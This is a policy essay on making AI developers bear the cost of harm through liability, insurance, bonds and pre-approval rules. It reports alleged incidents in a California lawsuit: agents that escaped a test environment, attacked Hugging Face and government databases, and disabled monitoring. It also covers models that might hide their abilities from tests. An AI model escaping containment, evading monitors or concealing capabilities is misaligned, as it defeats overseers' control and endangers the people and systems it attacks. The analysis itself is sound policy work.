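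Ramakrishnan thinks Weil interprets negligence too narrowly. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could likewise find that a developer was negligent to release a model whose behaviour it couldn't predict. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that argued it had no way to reduce the danger would risk punitive damages for recklessness. That would make one of the legal obstacles Weil describes smaller than Weil believes, at least in the worst cases.

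Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would suppress useful abilities. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers break in and defenders fix the flaws. A developer that had to pay for every attack might remove the ability, even if it prevented more harm than it caused. Weil would subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would still leave the developer better off removing that ability, and that a subsidy precise enough to prevent this would be very hard to run.

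His most surprising argument concerns developers that can't pay. Extra care reduces the chance of a disaster under both strict liability and negligence, but under negligence it can also save the developer from having to pay at all if one happens. He gives the example of a developer with $5 billion that risks a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose basic, advanced or comprehensive safety measures. The table adds the cost of each choice to the expected loss.

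| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for society | Total for developer: strict liability | Total for developer: negligence, court requires advanced | Total for developer: negligence, court requires comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
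| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Comprehensive measures are best for society, but strict liability leads the developer to choose basic ones. Negligence does better if a court treats advanced measures as reasonable care, because the developer then spends $50 million and avoids liability. With these numbers, negligence gives some incentive to adopt comprehensive measures but not enough, though Ramakrishnan calls the incentive significant. If the court requires comprehensive measures, the developer would rather take basic ones and risk bankruptcy. Comprehensive measures would be cheaper for the developer only if it had more than $30 billion, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability, so negligence reduces the judgment-proof problem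 but doesn't remove it.

### Reasons not to look for danger

Ramakrishnan's main warning, which applies to both rules, is that developers who study the dangers of their models produce evidence that victims can use in court. That evidence may show that the model caused the harm. It may also show that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

Suppose a model may do $100 million of harm, and without a study of its risks, victims have a 10% chance of proving that the model was responsible. The developer expects to pay $10 million. A study that raised the victims' chance to 50% would raise the expected payment to $50 million. Unless the study leads to fixes that prevent most of the harm, the developer saves money by not doing it. Negligence law partly offsets this, since a developer can cite its research as evidence of care.

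Makers of chemicals and other dangerous products have the same incentive. Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse for AI because most of the expertise is inside the companies and some of the most serious risks are still poorly understood. The incentive can also affect how a company releases a model. There may be a record of what attackers did if they used a model on the developer's servers, but if they downloaded the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model they used. Releasing the weights can therefore carry less legal risk for the company, even though it is more dangerous.

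Liability can also make a developer more reckless after a disaster. Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to lose a case for $150 billion. Its shareholders will be left with nothing unless it earns more than $50 billion first. A rushed model with a 10% chance of earning $60 billion would appeal to them, even if it would probably do more harm, because they have nothing left to lose. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection".

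He suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate or disclose harm, or if they don't hire independent evaluators. But he doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the problem, and concludes that developers also need duties that apply before harm occurs. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

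### The attack on Hugging Face

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the state's Attorney General, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face after escaping a test environment. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also describes attacks by OpenAI's agents on foreign government databases holding health information and on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

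The state has yet to prove most of these allegations. If they are true, the attack looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. The damage was presumably small enough for OpenAI to pay for, but models with the same abilities might have attacked a hospital or a power company.

But California is not seeking punitive damages based on that larger risk. It relies on two other claims: that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance (conduct that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community), and that OpenAI broke the state's unfair-competition law, partly by misleading customers and the public about how safely it tested its models.

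The penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control is a violation, at $2,500 each, the total is $200,000 for each defendant. If each of a million misled customers is a violation, the total is $2.5 billion. Neither figure measures the risk of a catastrophe. If each of the 80 incidents had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm was $800 million.

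California wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. That order may matter more than the money when the potential harm is too large for OpenAI to pay for, because it would work regardless of OpenAI's ability to pay. A court can require better containment without waiting for a catastrophe or estimating its cost. The order would come after many tests had taken place, but it could make later ones safer.

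OpenAI said it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since the attack. It has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. That is a reasonable response to an accident, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI should have had adequate safeguards before the tests.

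The case also supports Ramakrishnan's warning. Boone reports that the state cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer could conclude that it should publish less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The alleged obstruction did not keep OpenAI out of court, though it may have limited the state's claims.

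### What does an unsafe test earn?

The profits California demands are hard to identify, because nobody pays a developer to run an unsafe test. OpenAI was experimenting with the models, not selling them. Its gain is whatever it saved by not testing safely, plus anything it learned or built sooner as a result.

The amount a developer saves by skipping safeguards is the easiest part of its benefit to estimate. Suppose a secure, monitored test environment would cost $20 million and delay a model by 30 days. If each day is worth $2 million, as in the earlier estimate for a company of Anthropic's size, the developer gains $80 million by skipping it: $20 million in avoided costs and $60 million from avoiding the delay. None of that money appears as revenue from the test, so a court would have to estimate the amount.

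The improved model is harder to deal with. A developer may train the next version on agents' attempts at a task, so practice at breaking into computers can make that version better at it. If the model later earns $10 billion, the developer would have earned most of that even if it had tested safely. But if the agents learned something from real systems that they could not have learned in a properly isolated test, part of the model's ability is a gain from the violation, and that ability would remain in the weights after the developer paid the $80 million.

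The developer also keeps the lessons it learned, and a court would not want to take all of them away. OpenAI presumably learned from the attack how its agents escape and why its monitoring missed them, and forgetting this would make the next test more dangerous. A court could order OpenAI to share those lessons with other developers, except for details that could help an attacker, which would have to be withheld. Sharing them would remove some of OpenAI's advantage and make everyone safer.

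As with other violations, taking back the $80 million would not be enough to deter a developer. If the state detects and proves one such violation in four, the developer must expect to pay more than $320 million in total if caught. A judgment based on the profits of unsafe testing would therefore need large penalties on top, and a company might still prefer paying them to losing a month to its rivals.

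### Suing the chief executive

A fine on the company may do little to deter an executive who can sell their shares before the judgment. California's suit names only two OpenAI companies and 100 defendants the state has yet to identify. Florida has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns ChatGPT, not the Hugging Face attack. It alleges that the chatbot aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. It also alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and deployment, chose which features went into production and benefited from those decisions. The suit has ten counts and seeks damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI says it continually improves ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress and direct users to real-world help,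 NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports. Private plaintiffs have also sued Altman, including in the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

The claims against Altman matter because a company normally protects its managers from its debts, but not from liability for wrongs they personally commit. If Florida proves its case, selling shares or changing jobs would not free him from the judgment. A personal penalty can also be much smaller than one for the company. In the earlier example, deterring the company takes a $16 billion fine, but an executive with a 0.1% stake gains only $4 million, so a personal fine above $16 million is enough. Many executives could pay that, so personal liability avoids part of the judgment-proof problem. It also works even if the company keeps the model.

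Personal liability works only if the executive pays. Companies often promise to cover their managers' legal costs and buy insurance for them, which moves the loss back to shareholders and insurers. A legislature could forbid both for serious safety violations. Executives who risked ruin might then reject useful projects, since they would bear the losses personally and receive only a small share of the profits. Losing $16 million may also do little to deter a founder who expects to become extraordinarily rich or who believes that a rival would be more dangerous.

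Personal liability also gives executives a reason to avoid knowing about dangers. Florida's case relies on Altman's alleged close involvement, so a more cautious chief executive might leave safety decisions to a committee and ask for no written reports. Ramakrishnan suggests a rule that would counteract this. If a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe and had not hired competent independent evaluators to look for that kind of risk, its officers and directors would personally owe the victims compensation. They could pay only a tiny part of the damages from a $10 trillion disaster, but they could avoid personal liability under this rule by hiring such evaluators.

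## Can insurance or money posted in advance do better?

A legislature can also require a developer to arrange money for compensation before any harm occurs. Under compulsory insurance, the developer may not train or release a model until an insurer has agreed to pay for harm up to a set amount. Under a bonding rule, the developer deposits money with the state or gets another company to guarantee a payment. Either way, some money will be available when a court orders compensation, and the developer bears a cost years before any judgment.

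### How a premium can change a decision

Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion wants to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. A $50 million precaution would halve that chance, preventing $100 million of harm on average. Because the start-up can't lose more than it is worth, the precaution would save it only $5 million on average, so it releases the model without the precaution.

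Now suppose the law requires $20 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges what it expects to pay out, with nothing added for expenses or profit. The premium is $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the precaution is worth buying. The table gives the start-up's total expected cost under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | Does the start-up take it? |
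|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | $55 million | No |
| $20 billion of cover, premium based on risk | $200 million | $150 million | Yes |
| $20 billion of cover, flat premium | $200 million | $250 million | No |
| $2 billion of cover, premium based on risk | $30 million | $65 million | No |

The premium also affects whether the start-up releases the model at all. If the start-up expected to earn $120 million from the release, it would go ahead uninsured, but not if the cheapest way to release the model cost $150 million.

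Insurance at a flat premium can make the start-up more careless than it would be with no insurance. Uninsured, it would pay $3 million for a precaution that halved the risk, because the precaution would save it $5 million. With full cover at a flat premium, the precaution would save it nothing, so it wouldn't buy it. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

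Insurers can limit moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance encourages, in several ways. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists deductibles, premiums that reflect each customer's risk, monitoring, safety conditions and refusal to insure. An insurer can also refuse a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI agents, argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the carelessness.

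A liability insurer charges for the damages it expects to pay, which may be much less than the harm. If victims could prove what caused their losses in only one case in four, the start-up's premium would fall to $50 million. The precaution would then save the start-up $25 million, half of what the precaution costs. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on a California policy report, makes the more general point that insurance is unlikely to work without liability behind it.

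### Oil wells and fuel tanks

Texas tried something similar with oil and gas companies. Somebody has to plug a well when it stops producing, but a small driller could go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. A 2001 law extended the bond requirement to all operators. The Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* (2026) requires an operator to post $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

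Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effect by comparing companies already bonded with those not yet due to renew their annual licences. Each company had to comply when it renewed, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when the rule applied to them.

Among the smallest fifth of companies, the share leaving the industry rose from 16.5% to 28.3% in a year, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7%, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Output at the smaller companies fell by about 5%, and it did not measurably change at licence renewal in the years before and after. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by companies leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%.

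The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the companies providing the cover based their prices partly on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. Small drillers broke water-protection rules less often after the change, but large ones behaved much as before. Part of the improvement came about because the worst operators went out of business, and larger companies with better records took over most of their production.

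The Texas bonds were small compared with the cost of cleaning up the wells. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) puts the average cost of plugging a well on federal land and restoring the surface at $71,000. At that rate, ten wells would cost $710,000, and a $25,000 bond would cover less than 4% of that. The bonds probably worked because drillers had to stop if they could neither get a bond company to accept them nor find the cash.

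Studies of underground fuel tanks give better evidence on how insurers set prices. Petrol stations must be able to pay for cleaning up leaks, and many states set up funds that charged owners much the same whatever the condition of their tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White examined 14 years of data and found that leaks fell by more than 20% after Michigan closed its fund and owners turned to private insurers. That meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners replaced or closed them sooner. Insurers can easily check a tank's age and whether it has a double wall, but it is much harder for them to find out what a new AI model might do.

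Bonds also lose their effect if they are too small or if companies find ways around them. *Managing Environmental Liability* (Ho) found that bonds did not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of 13 states. ProPublica describes companies that go bankrupt rather than plug their wells, because plugging costs more than the tiny bond they would get back. Other companies sell their wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) found that low-revenue wells often pass to companies with less revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a sale. An AI developer could similarly move a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, unless the rule also covered the parent company.

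Governments can also weaken the bond requirement. In June 2026, the US Interior Department announced that it would cut the bond for drilling on federal land from $500,000 to $25,000, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*. The aim was to encourage drilling, and a government that wanted to encourage AI development could cut AI bonds too.

### The nuclear pool

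Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring catastrophes. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance with a limit on what the industry has to pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers:

- The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. For a site with one reactor, this costs about $1.1 million a year on average.
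- If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

With a small surcharge, this provides more than $16 billion. Congress has to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and then no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so paying the full $158 million would take more than six years.

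No accident has reached the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The scheme compensated people quickly, but nobody knows how well it would handle a disaster costing $50 billion.

The pool's effect on safety is also hard to judge. A $10 billion accident would cost the owners $100 million per reactor, and the owner of the failed reactor would pay the same share as the others. That owner would also lose its plant, which is a strong reason to be careful but would be one without the pool too. The pool does give owners a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island they set up a joint body to inspect plants, though they also feared that another accident would bring tougher regulation or end public support for nuclear power.

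A pool of AI developers would have far fewer members than the pool of reactor owners. If five developers shared a $20 billion layer equally, each would owe $4 billion for an accident at any of them, so each would have a far stronger reason to watch the others than a reactor owner has. But the developers are competitors and might not let rivals inspect their unreleased models.

### What cover can AI developers buy?

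Developers can't yet buy anything close to $20 billion of cover for AI risks. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in the settlement over pirated books. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that the developer owns. A captive can set money aside for claims, but the developer still bears its own risk, and no outsider has a reason to check the developer's behavior.

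Ordinary business insurance may already cover some smaller harms, such as those caused by an AI agent's coding error. Trout expects it to exclude most catastrophes, including war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Insurers are now removing AI from ordinary policies too. By 2026, more than 60 insurance groups had asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, and regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an accusation. Insurers may not use every exclusion that regulators approve. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use one.

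A few specialists sell cover for AI, mostly to businesses that use models or build products on them. Munich Re pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), offers up to $50 million to customers that pass an audit against its own safety standard, AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter. AIUC's policy is close to what economists hope for, because customers must meet safety conditions to get cover. But $50 million is about two and a half days of Anthropic's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, so a policy of that size would hardly affect a leading developer's decisions.

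Some of the people warning about gaps in insurance cover have something to sell. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, says insurers are removing AI cover faster than they add it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that never mention them. Some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a market to develop by itself, as one did for cyberattacks.

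Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. The American bills that CSIS discusses call for audits or independent verification rather than insurance.

### Why insurers struggle to price AI

Insurers can price car accidents because they have seen millions of them, but AI claims are few and vary enormously. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The models also change faster than claims accumulate, and outsiders can't test the most capable ones if developers restrict access to them. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability. By CSIS's account, generative AI failed three outright, including the tests for the largest possible loss and for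 whether the insurer can learn what the customer knows.

Insurers can price a risk even when there are few past claims. Nuclear insurers started with almost none and had to rely on engineering studies and inspections. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects AI insurers to do the same by modelling how a disaster could happen. AI insurers' estimates could be badly wrong, but a developer also has to estimate the risk when deciding whether to release a model, and it has a stronger reason to be optimistic.

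More data would not solve the problem of losses that happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim every year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. If all the businesses use the same model and one fault affects them all, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which few insurers could survive. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry can't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

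Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that AI policy should not count on insurers to enforce safety. They found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and did not consistently enforce their requirements. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks. An article in Tech Policy Press is more positive and credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a standard precaution.

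Both accounts can be right. An insurer can easily check whether a company uses a second login step, much as it can check the age of a fuel tank, but it can't easily check whether the company's security is good overall. AI insurers could probably enforce a rule that developers run a particular test in an isolated environment. They would have more trouble judging whether the test would catch a model that hides what it can do.

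Competition made the problem worse in cyber insurance, because a stricter insurer could lose customers to a more lenient one. Trout proposes a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers it covers. The law would require cover only for catastrophes, and a developer could not use its own captive insurer to provide it. The mutual could pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone, since rivals would benefit from it too. But it would be inspecting its own owners, who might all prefer lower premiums and less scrutiny.

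### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

Even a mature insurance market could cover only a small part of the largest disasters. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. For a $10 trillion disaster, that would raise the share of the harm that a $100 billion developer takes into account from 1% to 1.2%. Trout accepts that insurance would do little about the largest developers' inability to pay, and expects it to help more by countering overconfidence and the pressure to race. Insurance could make a real difference to a start-up worth $1 billion that might cause $5 billion of harm.

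*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes several sources of money beyond ordinary insurance. In one version, according to CSIS, private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million and an industry pool would cover tens of billions above that. The government would pay only after the pool ran out. CSIS prefers this order because developers would lose their own money before taxpayers lost any. It also points out that an AI failure would be harder to define than a reactor accident, since it could affect thousands of businesses at once, in many places and under different regulators.

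Catastrophe bonds could bring in other investors. A developer or its insurer might sell $1 billion of three-year bonds and hold the money in a separate account. If no catastrophe happens, investors get their money back with generous interest. If one does, the money goes to the victims, even if the developer couldn't have paid them itself. The interest rate would also reflect investors' view of the risk, so a careful developer might pay less. But the rate would normally be fixed once the bonds were sold, so extra care would save the developer nothing until it sold new ones.

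The bonds need a precise definition of the event that triggers payment. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and settled only in January 2024. A dispute over whether an AI agent, a careless user or a foreign government caused a disaster could easily take as long.

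The state could also insure risks that nobody else will. If it did so for free, it would subsidise the most dangerous projects. Trout would charge developers a premium based on risk, which would work like a tax on expected harm. The earlier release, with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, would carry a premium of about $100 billion, far more than the $2 billion the developer stood to earn. Unlike damages, the premium would work even if the disaster left no court able to collect them.

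Officials would still have to estimate the risk. If they put the chance at 0.01% instead of 1%, the premium would be $1 billion and the release would go ahead. Weil's punitive damages depend on a similar estimate, but officials would have to make this one before any near miss, and the developer would probably lobby them for a lower figure.

### Insurance and the retained gain

These arrangements mainly address harm that a developer can't pay for. Insurance does little about a developer that keeps a $4 billion gain after breaking a rule, because an insurer cares about how much it may have to pay victims. If a developer trains a forbidden model and guards it well, the insurer may consider it a good customer, however much it earns from the model.

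Insurance could weaken deterrence if it paid the penalty, but the law usually prevents this for deliberate violations. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss that the insured caused by a wilful act, and California does not let insurers cover punitive damages. Many other places have similar rules, which often extend to fines. Under these rules, the developer pays for a deliberate violation itself, so its incentive to commit one is the same as it would be without insurance. The rules may leave victims worse off, because the insurer can refuse to pay when the developer behaved worst. A legislature could fix this by making the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

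Insurance could affect deliberate violations mainly through inspections. If an insurer's inspections doubled the chance of enforcement, they would halve the fine needed to deter a violation with a permanent gain. But an insurer that finds a violation may just raise the premium or cancel the policy. For inspections to increase the chance of a penalty, the law would have to require insurers to report violations to the regulator.

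With a forfeitable deposit, the developer hands over money before training and loses it if a court or regulator finds that it broke the rule, even if nobody was harmed. In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2025) combine insurance with forfeitable collateral for AI agents that do business online, though their aim is to make the agents trustworthy, not to police how a developer trained them. A deposit for training would work like a fine that the developer has already shown it can pay, so for the violation worth $4 billion, it would have to exceed the same $16 billion.

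Locking up that much money is expensive for developers that obey the rule. Suppose the state holds $16 billion for five years at 4% interest, while the developer could have earned 15% by investing it. The developer would lose about $6.3 billion in present value whether or not it broke the rule, so breaking the rule would put only the remaining $9.7 billion at risk. With a one-in-four chance of forfeiting the money, the expected loss from a violation would be $2.4 billion, which is too little to deter it.

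A surety bond would cost less. A bond company guarantees the payment for a fee, and the developer keeps its money to invest. If the developer breaks the rule, the bond company pays the state and then claims the money back from the developer. Unlike insurance, this leaves the loss with the company that broke the rule. A bond company would want to know whether it could recover $16 billion, and would probably turn down many start-ups or ask them for collateral. As in Texas, some would have to leave the industry.

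Deposits make most sense for duties that a regulator can check quickly. Suppose a developer must run a safety test before release, and gets its deposit back six months later if it produces the results. Requiring this proof might raise the chance of enforcement to 0.9. The deposit would have to be a little over $4.4 billion, or about $4.7 billion to make up for the delay, and an honest developer would lose roughly $0.2 billion while the money was tied up. Deposits are harder to use against unlawful training data, because the evidence may take years to emerge. If the state returned the deposit after six months, the developer would already have its money back when the violation was discovered, and would still have the model.

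## Which rules can stop the gain before it exists?

If a regulator could stop a developer from building or selling a model until somebody had checked it, a court would have much less gain to take back later. Such rules also have drawbacks, and the economist Steven Shavell, who also analysed the judgment-proof problem, set out a way to weigh regulation against liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

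### Shavell's four factors

Shavell asks who understands the risk, who can pay for the harm, who is likely to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works better when the people creating a risk understand it better than a regulator does, because a poorly informed regulator will be too strict with some companies and too lax with others. AI developers do know more about their models than officials do. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. But OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, so developers can know more than regulators and still know little. Liability can also discourage developers from studying dangers,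 whereas a regulator can make them run tests and hand over the results.

Regulation works better than liability when the company could not pay for the harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors in November of that year that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. This factor matters less in copyright and privacy cases because the largest developers can usually pay.

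Regulation also has an advantage when companies often escape lawsuits. Shavell expected them to escape when harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. People whose photos helped train a model may never find out, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which downloaded model the attackers used. Curl and Rozenshtein add that a system relying on lawsuits is likely to undercompensate people who can't afford lawyers and large groups whose members each lose only a little.

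Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to check everybody. This advantage is smaller for the most advanced AI models, because only a few companies train them. Spending $5 million to review a $500 million training run would add 1% to its cost. Delay would cost the developer more. A 30-day review would cost $60 million at the earlier estimate of $2 million per day of delay for a company of Anthropic's size.

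For dangerous capabilities, the main argument for relying on liability alone is that regulators know too little. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is more valuable when a harm is irreversible or happens too fast for anyone to respond. The case for regulation is weaker for unlicensed training data, because a large developer can compensate owners who find out their data was used.

### Data and training

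The earliest rule could require the proof of lawful origin that Utsunomiya and colleagues favour, and could apply before the developer copies any data. If this worked, the developer would not save the licence fee or months of negotiation, and its staff would learn nothing from data it had no right to use.

However, Utsunomiya and colleagues also say that modern datasets are too large for developers to realistically remove every protected item before training. A duty to record each source is more practical than a duty to clear each item. Software can do some of the checking. EU copyright law generally lets developers mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form, and a program can look for the opt-out before it copies a page.

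An auditor could check a random sample of the records. If 1% of the listed sources lack a valid licence, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But a developer that used a pirate library would presumably leave it off the list, so the auditor would also need evidence that the developer trained only on the listed data.

A new data rule would also favour developers that had already trained their models. They could use those models to generate synthetic data while newcomers paid for licences. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover synthetic data from older models.

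Requiring approval before a large training run would block more of the gain than any later rule. Without a training run, there are no weights to sell, copy or distil, and the staff learn much less. This matters most for a forbidden capability, because everything the developer earns from it is gain from the violation.

Lawmakers usually define a large training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which a developer can estimate in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the EU threshold in about three days and California's in about 29.

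A cluster of that size is hard to hide, and a regulator could require data-centre operators to ask for proof of approval before they start a job. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a US step in this direction, an order by President Biden that provided for reports on large computing clusters and identity checks on cloud customers. President Trump repealed it in January 2025.

Computing is only a rough measure of danger, though. If the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes just over 10^26 operations to train today will take about a ninth of that in two years, far below California's threshold. Developers can also adapt to limits on computing. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Chinese companies that responded to US export controls on chips by building advanced models with less computing.

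The regulator would also have to assess a model that doesn't exist yet. It could review the developer's security and testing plans, approve the start of the run, and require periodic pauses to test saved checkpoints. If a forbidden ability appeared 60% of the way through, the developer would have to stop. It would still have the checkpoint, so the regulator would need to make sure the developer deleted it before anyone trained it further.

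### Internal use and release

After training, a rule can only limit what the developer does with the weights. It could require the developer to test and contain a new model before staff or AI agents start working with it. This could prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. It would also stop the developer from using the model to write code, run experiments or produce training data for a successor.

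Internal use is the hardest stage to check because outsiders cannot see it. A regulator would need access to the developer's logs, inspectors on site, or employees willing to report violations. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 want a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Nobody has a reliable way to ensure that, so the order could amount to a ban on developing such models.

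A release is much easier to see. Requiring approval at this stage blocks the revenue and customers that a release would bring, but the developer keeps the weights and what its staff learned, and can keep using the model internally. If the developer plans to publish the weights, this is also the last chance to prevent a release that nobody can undo. The main drawback is delay, which hurts users as well as the developer if the model turns out to be safe.

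### What the law requires in December 2026

No law appears to require a developer to get a government's approval before training a large model. The EU and California have narrower duties.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | None |
| Large training run | Notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that a model will pass it | None |
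| Internal use | No approval needed, and the Act exempts much research and testing | Cover internal use in a published safety framework and send the state summaries of its catastrophic risks |
| Release | Assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a report on the model and its risk assessments |

Most of California's duties in the table apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act imposes largely similar requirements, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, but doesn't take effect until January 2027. Both states mainly require developers to write down their safety practices, follow them and report serious incidents, and don't restrict what a developer that does this can train.

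The EU's data duties are also weaker than a licence. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes the summary of training content as "sufficiently detailed", but a summary does not prove that the developer had the right to use each source. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had stronger powers to enforce these duties. 高 explains that Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, obtain access to it and order changes. The Commission can also have a model taken off the market. In *The EU can now inspect AI models*, Stan (2026) reports that it can evaluate a model before release. But the developer does not have to wait for an evaluation, so it can release the model and start earning unless the Commission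 acts.

The Commission may not act quickly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. Its other sources of information include a public complaints form and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Commission may have less power over experiments. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations.

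China comes closer to requiring approval in advance. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering certain services to the public. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

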